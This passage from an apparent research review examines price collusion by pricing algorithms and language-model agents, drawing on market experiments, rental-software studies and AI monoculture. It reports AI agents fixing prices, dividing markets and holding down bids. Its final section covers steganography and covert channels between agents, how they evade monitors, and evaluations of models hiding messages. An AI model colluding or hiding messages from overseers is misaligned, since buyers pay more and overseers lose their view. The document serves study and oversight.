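The content of the notes seems to affect prices, beyond any effect of erasing the old ones. The researchers also erased the old notes when they implanted advice to undercut the competitor, and in that case prices fell by 0.038. The experiment measured only the next price in an early round, so it does not show how much of the eventual overcharge comes from fear of a price war.

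In practice, the agents retaliated mildly. In rounds 101 to 300 under the first instruction, a 10-cent lower price from the rival was associated with a price about 1 cent lower from the agent in the next round. Under the second instruction, the agent's price was about 0.2 cents lower. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so a response faded over several rounds. Fish and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with a reward-punishment strategy.

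A response this weak would not deter many price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one cuts to 1.62 for a single round, gaining about 0.03 in that round. If the rival responds like the average agent under the first instruction, the lower prices that follow cost the undercutter less than 0.02 in total, even if it values future profit as much as current profit. On these figures, the agents expected a harsher punishment than they would have received, and part of the collusion would count as spurious in the sense used for Q-learning. However, the averages come from ordinary price movements, and the agents might react more strongly to a large, deliberate cut. A forced price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used would show whether they do.

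The researchers also paired an agent given the first instruction with one given the second. Both still charged supracompetitive prices, but the agent with the second instruction charged less and earned more. Pairs of models from different companies show the same pattern, in which one seller keeps prices high and the other profits from it.

### Four models in one market

Lee shortened the instruction and notes from this design and moved the experiment to the four-seller market described earlier. The sellers ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a Flash model from DeepSeek. These were the cheapest models each company offered, and Lee set their reasoning to the lowest level. Lee tested 11 market compositions: four used a single model for all sellers, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one used all four models. Lee ran each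 composition 20 times for 200 rounds and measured the last 50 rounds.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit (of 20) | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
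| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

Claude markets captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn, Gemini markets 72 percent, and DeepSeek markets 24 percent. GPT markets captured none of it because the sellers often priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the joint-monopoly price of 2.05, and at those prices many buyers buy nothing. The GPT agents' plans contained only a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices, with no profit calculations. Four Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, the price every Gemini agent chose in the first round. Largely because of those four runs,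 buyers in Gemini markets were worse off on average than they would have been under a cartel.

Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Averaged over all runs, the index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before both models nearly stopped changing them, so markets that started higher tended to settle higher. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. On Lee's main test, no single mixed market differs reliably from its component models once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than any one row of the table.

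### Why the price leader earns less

In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, each DeepSeek seller attracts 25 percent of buyers and earns 0.197 per round, while each Gemini seller attracts 20 percent and earns 0.167. The Gemini sellers keep the general price level up, which benefits all the sellers, but the DeepSeek sellers earn more because their slightly lower prices attract more buyers. Lee points out that the older economic theory of price leadership predicts this result.

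A leader could end the arrangement by matching a rival's lower price, but Gemini usually did not. When a rival newly undercut a Gemini agent after round 30, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for Claude and 31 percent for DeepSeek. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. The seller that leads prices up is therefore often not the one that gains most, which matters when courts decide whom to hold liable.

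Under the strategy test, these markets look less collusive than their profits suggest. Undercutting three rivals at the joint-monopoly price is very profitable, and Gemini or Claude agents might have been slow to respond once prices had settled. Most of these agents hardly experimented at that stage, and Claude changed its price in only 3 percent of rounds after round 30. But during the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude had both responded to about half of new undercuts by cutting their own prices, so the agents had some reason to expect retaliation.

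The ranking of models probably won't last. Lee tested one prompt and one market, and a company's cheapest model may behave quite differently from its best one. One sign of this is that GPT-5 nano never settled on a price while GPT-5.2 kept prices high in a two-seller market, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

### Agents that can talk

In the experiments described so far, the agents could communicate only through prices. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave agents a private channel in one experiment from its August 2026 post *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Between three and eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. They began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate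 who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

This is explicit collusion, which readers can recognize without comparing prices with a benchmark. The second half of the experiment is harder to judge. Anthropic removed all direct channels and reports that the agents still colluded, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. But sellers of identical goods also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely, so matching alone is weak evidence of collusion. Readers would also need to know how high the matched price was, and the post does not give prices, profits or a competitive benchmark. It also omits which model the agents used, the number of runs and rounds, and the share of runs in which the agents colluded.

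The same post describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate but all defected at the same time, which left them all worse off. Anthropic attributes both results partly to the agents' similarity. Agents that run on the same model in similar circumstances tend to make the same choice, such as keeping prices high or ending cooperation.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, also found collusion when agents could talk. In its simulation Vending-Bench Arena, language models manage competing vending machines and can write to one another. Its 2026 post *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 got its competitors to fix prices. Fish and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that collusion could be more pronounced in real markets than in their own study, where agents could communicate only through prices.

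### Dividing markets and holding down bids

Sellers can also avoid competition by staying out of each other's territory. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two language agents choose how much of two goods to produce, instead of setting prices. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each agent could make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were the reverse. The agents saw the last 15 rounds and kept notes, but did not know that the game would end after 50 rounds.

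In the run the paper shows in most detail, which used GPT-4.1, each firm became the only producer of one good. Buyers' surplus was about 73 percent of the competitive level. By the same formulas, a full monopoly in each good would have reduced it to 67 percent and raised each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round. Many of the six models Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt consumers.

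Some of this division could be ordinary specialization, since each firm gave up the good that cost it more to make. However, GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, where specialization saves almost nothing. In the original version, a firm that re-entered its rival's market could have earned about 200 more per round until the rival reacted. No agent did this, and Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood re-entry would bring retaliation. The experiment does not rule out that the agents had stopped looking for better options.

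Bidders can collude against a seller in a similar way. In another experiment by Fish and colleagues, two GPT-4 agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same to both, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value and leave no profit. When the instructions reminded the agents that lower winning bids mean higher profits, each earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, compared with 0.6 percent when the instructions reminded them that higher bids win more often. Two agents that bid almost nothing and won equally often would each earn 50 percent, so even the first group was far from complete collusion. The experiment had only 12 runs with each instruction.

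In double auctions, buyers and sellers both make offers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that language model agents acting as sellers colluded more when they could message one another directly.

### Where high prices break down

Most of these experiments gave all the sellers similar goals and information, which real firms may not share. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. They made an agent patient or impatient by telling it to maximize profit over a longer or shorter period. Two patient agents settled on prices about 22 percent above the competitive level, while two impatient ones competed.

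When one agent was patient and the other was not, the overcharge fell to 10 percent. It fell to 7 percent when the agents had unequal access to data on their competitors' past prices, which agrees with Stigler's argument that sellers who cannot watch each other have trouble colluding. A patient language agent and a Q-learning program did not sustain collusion either. Prices were 2 percent above the competitive level when the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8 percent above it when the program was still adapting. When a larger version of the model was paired with a smaller one, the larger led and the smaller followed. The overcharge hardly changed, at 21 percent, but it took much longer to develop.

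Adding sellers eventually made collusion harder. The overcharge was 36 percent with three patient agents, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. The increase in the overcharge from two sellers to three doesn't necessarily mean that three collude better, because the gap between competitive and monopoly prices can grow with the number of sellers. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the monopoly price is about 31 percent above the competitive price with two sellers and 46 percent with three.

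Keppo and colleagues call collusion fragile for these reasons, and their results are evidence against the idea that language agents will collude in any market. But an overcharge of 7 or 10 percent still means that prices were above the competitive level. Their findings are compatible with Lee's, since Lee mixed models but gave them all the same goal and price history. Different goals and unequal information seem to disrupt collusion more reliably than differences between models do.

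Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) show in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on how a firm connects it to the market. They compared two designs in a market where products are identical and all buyers choose the cheapest, so competition should bring prices down almost to cost. In the first design, which is close to the one Fish and colleagues used, the model receives every past price, including its rival's, and sets a new price each round. Two of these agents kept prices so high that buyers got only 15 percent of the surplus. In the second design, the model receives a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and returns a set of probabilities for different prices, which the software uses to draw prices until the next update. Two of these agents competed, and buyers got 95 percent of the surplus.

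In further tests in a market with differentiated products, asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price cut the overcharge roughly in half, as did replacing the full history with a summary, and doing both reduced it further. With full histories and visible prices, 96 to 99 percent of the agents' notes discussed the rival, compared with 3 to 6 percent when the agents saw only summaries and no rival prices. Each variation had five runs with widely varying results, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

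Hiding rivals' prices does not always keep prices competitive, though. In two runs, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent of the first kind with one that saw only summaries and updated its price probabilities every round. When both could see the other's price, they settled near the highest price allowed, 0.36. When the second agent could not see its rival's price, the average price in the last 100 rounds was 0.26, still more than twice the competitive level of about 0.11. The second agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its rival kept returning to them. The second agent took 71 percent of the profit, much as the followers did in Lee's markets.

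Language agents that set high prices can also be exploited. One conventional learning program took 71 percent of the combined profit over 300 rounds by pricing one or two steps below a language agent. The program used its rival's prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The language agent gave up its high price after about 200 rounds. A firm facing such an agent would therefore have a reason to use different software, which would weaken the collusion. Firms might want language agents of the second design even without high prices, because these agents earned over 70 percent of the profit against several slower-learning programs by undercutting them.

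Bichler and colleagues avoid the word collusion, partly because of its legal meaning. They also say they did not establish whether a seller could have gained by abandoning a high price while its rivals kept to their strategies. Their results, like most results for language agents so far, satisfy the outcome test but leave the strategy test open. The design that produced high prices is also the easier one for a firm to set up, because online shops display their prices publicly and a raw price history needs no summarizing.

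## Real markets and shared pricing software

In an experiment, the researchers write the demand formula themselves, so they know the competitive price exactly, but nobody knows it for a real petrol station or apartment building. Economists who study real markets usually can't see the pricing programs either. They look for traces of the programs in price records, then compare sellers that seem to use pricing programs with sellers that don't.

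### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know when each station had adopted the software, so they searched each station's price record for a structural break, meaning a lasting change in something the software would affect, such as how often the station changed its price. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method.

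Simply comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead, because owners who expect good profits may be more willing to buy software. The economists therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters to predict adoption by the station, since conditions at a single station have little influence on what headquarters decides.

Assad and colleagues found that margins, the difference between price and cost, rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted but rose by 28 percent when both did, according to their 2020 working paper. The effect on the pump price is much smaller. If a station earns a margin of 8 cents on a litre that sells for 1.50 euros, a 28 percent higher margin adds a little over 2 cents, or 1.5 percent of the price.

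Better software alone would not easily produce this pattern. A program that merely estimated demand more accurately should also help both a station without competitors and the first adopter in a two-station market. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, conclude that adoption "may have softened competition."

The increase also came late, about a year after both stations adopted the software. The programs could have needed that time to learn not to undercut each other, or managers could have spent it adjusting the settings. If the programs learned, they probably weren't using ordinary Q-learning on live prices, which would have taken far longer than a year.

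The economists had no access to the software, so they could not check whether the programs punished price cuts or whether competing stations had bought the same product. The study gives fairly good evidence that competition weakened, but only indirect evidence that the programs learned to collude.

### Fast programs and fixed rules

Prices can also rise without any learning if one seller reacts faster than another. In a 2023 paper, Brown and MacKay showed that when only some sellers adopt faster pricing technology, prices rise for all of them. A shop that changes its prices once a week gains little by undercutting a rival that can respond within minutes, because the lower price attracts extra customers only until the rival responds.

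The two-seller market from the Q-learning experiments illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a slow seller sets its price first, and a fast program then charges whatever price earns it the most in that round. The slow seller does best at 1.64, and the program responds with about 1.55, both above the competitive price of 1.47. The slow seller earns 0.237 per round and the program 0.295, compared with 0.223 each under competition. Prices rise because the slow seller knows that the program will follow it part of the way up, not because the program punishes price cuts.

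This mechanism doesn't fit the German results very well. If software had made the first adopter faster than its neighbor, margins should have risen before the second station adopted.

Many sellers on Amazon use repricers, programs that calculate a seller's price from a rival's price by a fixed rule. Two such programs drove up the price of the fruit-fly textbook. Lee describes the pricing patterns that Musolff documented on Amazon in 2022 as consistent with tacit collusion. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that repricers usually cannot learn. If they keep prices high, it is because a person wrote or selected a rule that has that effect, perhaps without foreseeing it. The Amazon evidence is therefore relevant to whether automation raises prices, but it provides little information about whether programs discover collusion on their own.

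*The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole US economy and counts a firm as an adopter of AI pricing if it advertised a job that required AI skills and contained the word "pricing." The paper reports that the share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Adopters' sales, employment and markups (the ratio of price to cost) also grew faster than those of other firms. In a January 2026 summary, the Kansas City Fed linked each extra percentage point in a firm's share of such jobs to 0.3 percent more markup growth over the whole sample period. For example, one extra point would correspond to a markup of about 1.304 instead of 1.300.

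The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* acknowledges that a job advert is only a proxy for using the technology. Firms that are already growing may hire more AI specialists, so the software may not have caused the growth. Adams and colleagues can reproduce their findings with a model of a single monopolist that uses AI to learn about its customers. A monopolist has nobody to collude with, so higher markups among adopters are not, on their own, evidence of collusion.

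### From pooled data to a common price

Competitors that run separate programs can keep prices high only if each program responds to the other's prices in a suitable way. Competitors that buy their prices from the same supplier may not need this. The best-studied case is software that recommends rents to landlords, above all the products of the US company RealPage. The path from shared software to higher rents has four steps:

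1. Landlords give the supplier data about their buildings. The Roosevelt Institute's *Algorithmic Price Fixing and Housing Justice* lists occupancy, lease renewals, discounts and the rents that participating landlords charge.
2. The software combines these data and recommends a rent for each apartment.
3. Landlords follow the recommendation, at least most of the time.
4. If the recommended rent is the best one for that building alone, landlords are still competing. If it also takes into account what other clients gain when the building charges more, it will be higher.

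The fourth step determines whether the arrangement is collusive. Critics and litigants allege that landlords who use the software end up coordinating their rents without talking to one another. RealPage settled a US Department of Justice case against it.

Estimates of renters' behavior indicate how much a software supplier could gain for its clients. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that when a typical building raises its rent by 1 percent, it loses about 4.8 percent of its demand, mostly to other buildings. If every building does so, demand falls by about 1.9 percent. The standard pricing formula sets the profit-maximizing margin, as a share of the price, at 1 divided by this percentage loss. That gives 21 percent for a building pricing alone and 52 percent for all buildings pricing together. If an apartment costs its landlord 1,000 dollars a month to provide, the rent would be 1,264 dollars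 in the first case and 2,075 dollars in the second.

No supplier controls every building, so the second figure is an extreme. The White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings uses a RealPage pricing algorithm. To calculate the cost to renters, the CEA interpolated linearly between the two elasticities, 4.8 and 1.9, based on how widely landlords used the software. At a share of 25 percent, the elasticity is about 4.1, and the rent in the example becomes 1,325 dollars, 5 percent more than without coordination.

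This method shows what coordination would cost if it took place, but does not test whether it did. It also relies on elasticities from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently.

### Better forecasts or joint pricing

Calder-Wang and Kim did test for coordination. They used sources such as press releases, archived industry surveys and companies' social media profiles to identify which management companies had adopted pricing software, then matched this data with rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used such software. Until late 2017, the two main products were RealPage's YieldStar and Rainmaker's LRO. Rainmaker then sold LRO to RealPage.

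The software could raise rents in a boom simply by following demand more closely than a human manager does. A program that maximized the landlords' joint profit would raise them too, so a boom can't separate the two explanations. Other comparisons can help:

| Comparison | If the software follows demand more closely | If it maximizes joint profit | What Calder-Wang and Kim found |
|---|---|---|---|
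| Users and non-users in the 2008–2010 recession | Users have lower rents and fuller buildings | Users' rents are no lower and their buildings no fuller | Lower rents and fuller buildings |
| Users and non-users in the 2014–2016 recovery | Higher rents and emptier buildings | Higher rents and emptier buildings | Higher rents and emptier buildings |
| Users with more neighbors on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Higher rents and emptier buildings | Higher rents and emptier buildings |

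The recession results are strong evidence that the software does follow demand more closely, which benefited renters during the downturn. The last row points to coordination, especially because neighbors who used the other product made no clear difference. But it isn't conclusive, because rising costs in the neighborhoods where the software was most common would also have raised rents and lowered occupancy.

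Calder-Wang and Kim therefore estimated a model of how renters in ten cities choose apartments. Such a model lets economists calculate the margin each theory predicts and subtract it from the rent to get the costs the theory implies. Under the right theory, the unexplained part of those costs should be unrelated to factors that affect only demand or competition. Before the 2017 sale, joint profit maximization among users of the same product fit better on this test than separate profit maximization. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different products. The result for the merged company was not significant either, perhaps because RealPage had not yet combined the two systems.

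The difference between the two theories averaged $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $1.26 billion a year, though Calder-Wang and Kim give the total as about $1.5 billion.

Their test compares only two theories, and the better of the two could still be wrong. They did not have access to the algorithms, and say they cannot explain how the coordination arises or judge whether it is legal. The pooled data could instead change rents without any joint pricing, because a landlord who knows more about demand will set different rents even when competing as hard as before. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, have begun work on separating this information effect from collusion.

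Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol suggest another alternative, summarized by PYMNTS, a business publisher. A landlord may leave an apartment empty for a while, hoping to find a tenant who will pay more. Suppose a landlord can rent an apartment for the next 12 months at 1,500 dollars a month, or wait one month and then be equally likely to get 1,500 or 1,800. Waiting brings in 18,150 dollars on average over the year, compared with 18,000 for renting now. So a landlord acting alone can do best by leaving apartments empty and charging higher rents. Froeb and his co-authors also argue that landlords gain little from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, because a full building can't take in tenants who leave a more expensive one. In their view, this explains why the estimate of 25 dollars is so small.

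The argument makes vacancies alone weaker evidence of collusion. It is less clear why the value of waiting should depend on how many neighbors use the same product, and hardly at all on how many use a different one. Some coordination among users of the same software therefore seems more likely, although the software's better forecasts clearly explain part of the change in rents.

### When both sellers ask the same model

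Competitors may also get advice from the same source without signing up to any pricing service, simply because they happen to use the same language model. Cao and Hu (2026) ask whether this alone can raise prices in *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, first released as *LLM Collusion*.

Their market has two sellers and two prices. In the main example, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If they differ, the low-priced seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. The low price is always better for an individual seller, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sellers do what the model recommends, and the model works as follows:

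- In each round it is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which both sellers share. The probability of the high-price mode is θ, the model's propensity.
- Each seller's recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. A ρ of 1 means that the recommendation always matches, and a ρ of 0.5 makes it a coin toss.
- From time to time the provider retrains the model on the sellers' results. Retraining raises θ if high recommendations have earned more on average than low ones, and lowers it otherwise.

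If θ is one half, the two sellers receive the same recommendation with probability q = ρ² + (1 − ρ)². A seller told to charge the high price earns 3q + 1.5(1 − q) on average, and one told to charge the low price earns 2q + 3.5(1 − q). The seller told to charge the high price earns more on average when q is greater than 2/3, which requires ρ to be greater than about 0.789.

In general, two sellers who both charge the high price earn 2r each, where r lies between 1 and 2, and the threshold is

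ρ = (1 + √((2 − r) / r)) / 2.

It falls as the high price becomes more profitable, from 0.91 when r is 1.2 to 0.67 when r is 1.8.

Below the threshold, retraining drives θ to zero from any starting point, and both sellers end up competing. Above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. With r at 1.5 and ρ at 0.85, the sellers still end up competing if θ starts below 0.154, but if it starts higher, it moves to 0.846. Each seller then charges the high price in about 74 percent of rounds, and they capture 74 percent of the possible gain. The occasional low prices make the pattern harder to detect. If ρ is exactly 1, the sellers end up charging the high price in every round.

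Businesses usually want consistent advice, so they reduce the randomness in a model's answers, which raises ρ. Infrequent retraining can also favor high prices. When each update uses little data, chance results can push θ below 0.154, after which it tends to fall to zero. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each of several batch sizes, starting with θ at 0.5. When they retrained the model after every round, 15 percent of runs ended with high prices. The share was 70 percent with 4 rounds per update, 95 percent with 16 and 100 percent with 64.

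The result depends heavily on sellers following the recommendations. A seller who ignored a recommendation to charge the high price would earn 0.5 more, whatever its rival did. Retraining doesn't reveal this gain because it compares sellers who received different recommendations, and a seller told to charge the high price usually faces a rival told to do the same. In the terms used for Q-learning, the collusion is spurious because either seller could profit by undercutting without retaliation.

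Cao and Hu assume that sellers follow the advice because overriding it takes staff time. If sellers sometimes ignore it, the model treats this as a lower ρ, which pushes the market toward competition. Cao and Hu also assume that the provider learns how much the sellers earned. Several AI companies train on customers' conversations by default, but that doesn't show that any of them adjusts a model according to which prices were profitable.

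Using different providers should also lower ρ, though mixing models did not reliably reduce prices in Lee's experiments. Firms might prefer to use similar algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* shows in a formal model that more closely correlated pricing algorithms leave consumers worse off. The more sensitive consumers are to price, the stronger firms' incentive to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for coordination.

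However, companies that use the same tool do not necessarily act alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use one algorithm to find promising compounds. Only one company can patent each compound, so the companies have good reason to use the algorithm's ranking in different ways. Sellers who receive only a demand forecast can also choose how to use it, while sellers who automatically apply a price they receive cannot.

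### Making the same choice without talking

Agents that run on the same model can coordinate even if nobody retrains the model on their results. In an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents running on one model started work on the same game at the same time. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate working copy of the code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop." Two agents picked at random from the 30 had at least a 35 percent chance of having chosen the same name. In a writing exercise with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission."

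Human sellers who want to fix a price usually have to talk, because each might think of a different price. Copies of one model can agree on a price without talking if the same figure is the obvious choice for all of them, as when every Gemini agent in Lee's experiment opened at 3.00.

The agents' similarity determines which price they all choose, but it doesn't make that price profitable. The price of 3.00 was well above what a monopolist would charge. In another Anthropic experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They all set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

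Anthropic expects more variety among agents in real use, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Two shops that use the same model will give it different costs, stock levels and instructions, and any of these could lead to different prices. The agents are probably most alike when both shops buy the same finished pricing agent and connect it to the same public prices.

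## Hidden messages between language agents

Agents that do not arrive at the same price independently may have to communicate to agree on one, and written messages leave evidence. The agents in Anthropic's market experiment agreed on minimum prices in plain English, so anyone with access to their channel could have read the agreement. Agents that expect someone to read their messages have a reason to discuss permitted matters openly and hide the rest.

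### The prisoners and the warden

Gustavus Simmons described this situation in 1983 as the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can exchange notes only through a warden who reads everything. They must hide their secret in notes that look innocent, because anything odd would make the warden suspicious (*Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography*, 2024).

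Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking content so that an observer doesn't notice it. Encryption hides only the message's contents, so an observer can still see that a secret is being sent and block it.

A coded phrase, such as a remark about the weather that means "do not bid," can convey only the few meanings the parties agreed on in advance. If the remark fits the conversation, many researchers would call it a simple form of steganography, but a full steganographic system can carry any message up to a certain length.

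Agents can also coordinate without sending a message, as Lee's Gemini agents did on their opening price. A hidden message, by contrast, gives the receiver information that only the sender had.

Steganography is one kind of covert channel, a way of communicating that the system's designers did not intend. Another was the unauthorized message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July 2026, mentioned in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

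### Measuring how well a message is hidden

The warden's best hope is that notes with a hidden plan differ from ordinary ones. Christian Cachin turned this idea into a measure in 1998. Let C(x) be the probability of a text x among ordinary texts, and S(x) its probability among texts that carry a hidden message. The distance between the two, which *On The Limits Of Perfect Security For Steganographic System* (2013) writes out as a sum over all possible texts, is

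D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) × log₂(C(x) / S(x)).

The distance between the distributions of texts with and without a hidden message is zero if every text is equally likely in both. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) calls a system ε-secure if this distance stays below ε.

Suppose that an agent ends half of its ordinary notes with "Best wishes" and half with "Kind regards," but that 60 percent of its notes with a hidden message end with "Best wishes." If the notes are otherwise alike, the distance is

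0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.029 bits.

A warden who never accuses an innocent pair must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the guilty ones, where D is the distance in bits between innocent and guilty notes. This minimum is 98 percent after one note. Distances add for independent notes, so after 100 notes D is 2.9 bits and the minimum falls to 13 percent. A small difference in habits is therefore safe for a guilty pair in a short exchange but risky in a long one.

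A distance of exactly zero is possible in theory. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) proves this for texts from a source with limited memory, and shows that the hidden message can use nearly all of the text's entropy, the information in the writer's free choices. Other researchers have since extended perfect hiding to the output of generative AI models. A warden cannot detect such messages from the text alone, however much text there is.

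Cachin's measure also requires a known standard of ordinary text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this requirement is circular for the written reasoning of language models, because an auditor collecting ordinary samples would first have to know that they contain no hidden messages. Models also differ in how they normally write, so a standard taken from one may not suit another.

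They propose comparing how much a message helps two readers, the intended receiver and a trusted outsider of similar ability who does not know the code:

steganographic gap = receiver's gain from the message − outsider's gain from the message.

If a message raises the receiver's accuracy on a task from 25 to 95 percent and the outsider's from 25 to 30 percent, the gap between them is 65 percentage points. The auditor can measure this gap without decoding the message, but only with a task on which the hidden information would affect accuracy.

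### What hidden coordination requires

Agents may need to exchange very little information to collude. Eight bidders who take turns winning contracts need to know only whose turn it is, and identifying one bidder out of eight takes three bits. Rival sellers can signal whether to keep prices high with a single bit. A page of ordinary prose has room to hide far more than a few bits.

Hidden coordination still depends on four conditions:

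- The agents have a motive to hide what they are doing.
- They share a convention, so that the receiver reads the message as the sender meant it.
- The sender can encode the message without spoiling the text, and the receiver can decode it.
- The message survives whatever editing happens on the way.

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) were the first to formalize the problem for modern language models, in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*. In their threat model, several agents with their own objectives exchange messages while a monitor watches. The monitor may see only the messages or also the agents' internal states, and it may be passive or able to change the messages.

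Agents' incentive to collude secretly comes from how developers set their objectives. Motwani and colleagues split an agent's objective into a main goal, such as profit, and conditions on how to reach it, such as a ban on fraud. Collusion helps with the main goal, but detection brings a penalty under the conditions, so agents score highest when they collude secretly.

In the four-seller market, a seller earns 0.0815 per round from competing and 0.2011 from colluding. With a penalty of 0.15 for each round in which the monitor detects collusion, open collusion earns only 0.0511, so an agent that cannot hide it does better by competing. An agent that can hide it gains from colluding unless the monitor detects it in about 80 percent of rounds. If the penalty were 1.2, a detection rate of 10 percent would be enough to deter collusion. Training that rewards profit and punishes visible collusion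 gives agents an incentive to hide it, even if they have no intention to deceive.

In 2024 the second and third conditions were a serious obstacle. When two copies of GPT-4 had to choose a scheme independently, they picked the same simple scheme about 56 percent of the time and the same complex one about 16 percent. In group tests, the agents coordinated without an overseer noticing in about 26 percent of attempts. Motwani and colleagues concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from models of the time, but warned that abilities were rising quickly.

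*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with software tools could build well-hidden channels, and that the main obstacle had become agreeing on the details without communicating first.

### What models can do when asked

Most evaluations ask a model to hide a message and then ask another model, or a second copy of the same model, to find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, did this with three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models answered everyday requests while hiding a short message according to one of six rules, producing 7,200 texts. A program then checked each text for the message, independently of the model that had to read it, so the researchers could tell failures of hiding from failures of reading.

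Both kinds of failure were common. Under the most demanding rule, Gemini followed the instructions completely in 338 of 400 texts, Claude in 262 and GPT in 17. Most of the GPT texts were too short to hold the message. In 168 texts across the whole experiment, the program could reconstruct a message that the reading model had missed.

The models also differed greatly in how well they recovered messages. Given the same 158 texts, nearly all of which Gemini had written, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude 1. Much of this gap arose because GPT and Claude had not been told where to look. On another set of 72 texts by Gemini, Claude recovered 5 messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained this, while GPT improved from 16 to 30.

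Gemini's success rate partly reflects good guessing. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini still returned the original in 44 of 58 cases and the changed version in only 4. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini probably fills in whatever makes a plausible word. This would be less useful for a price or a bid, where any digit is as plausible as another.

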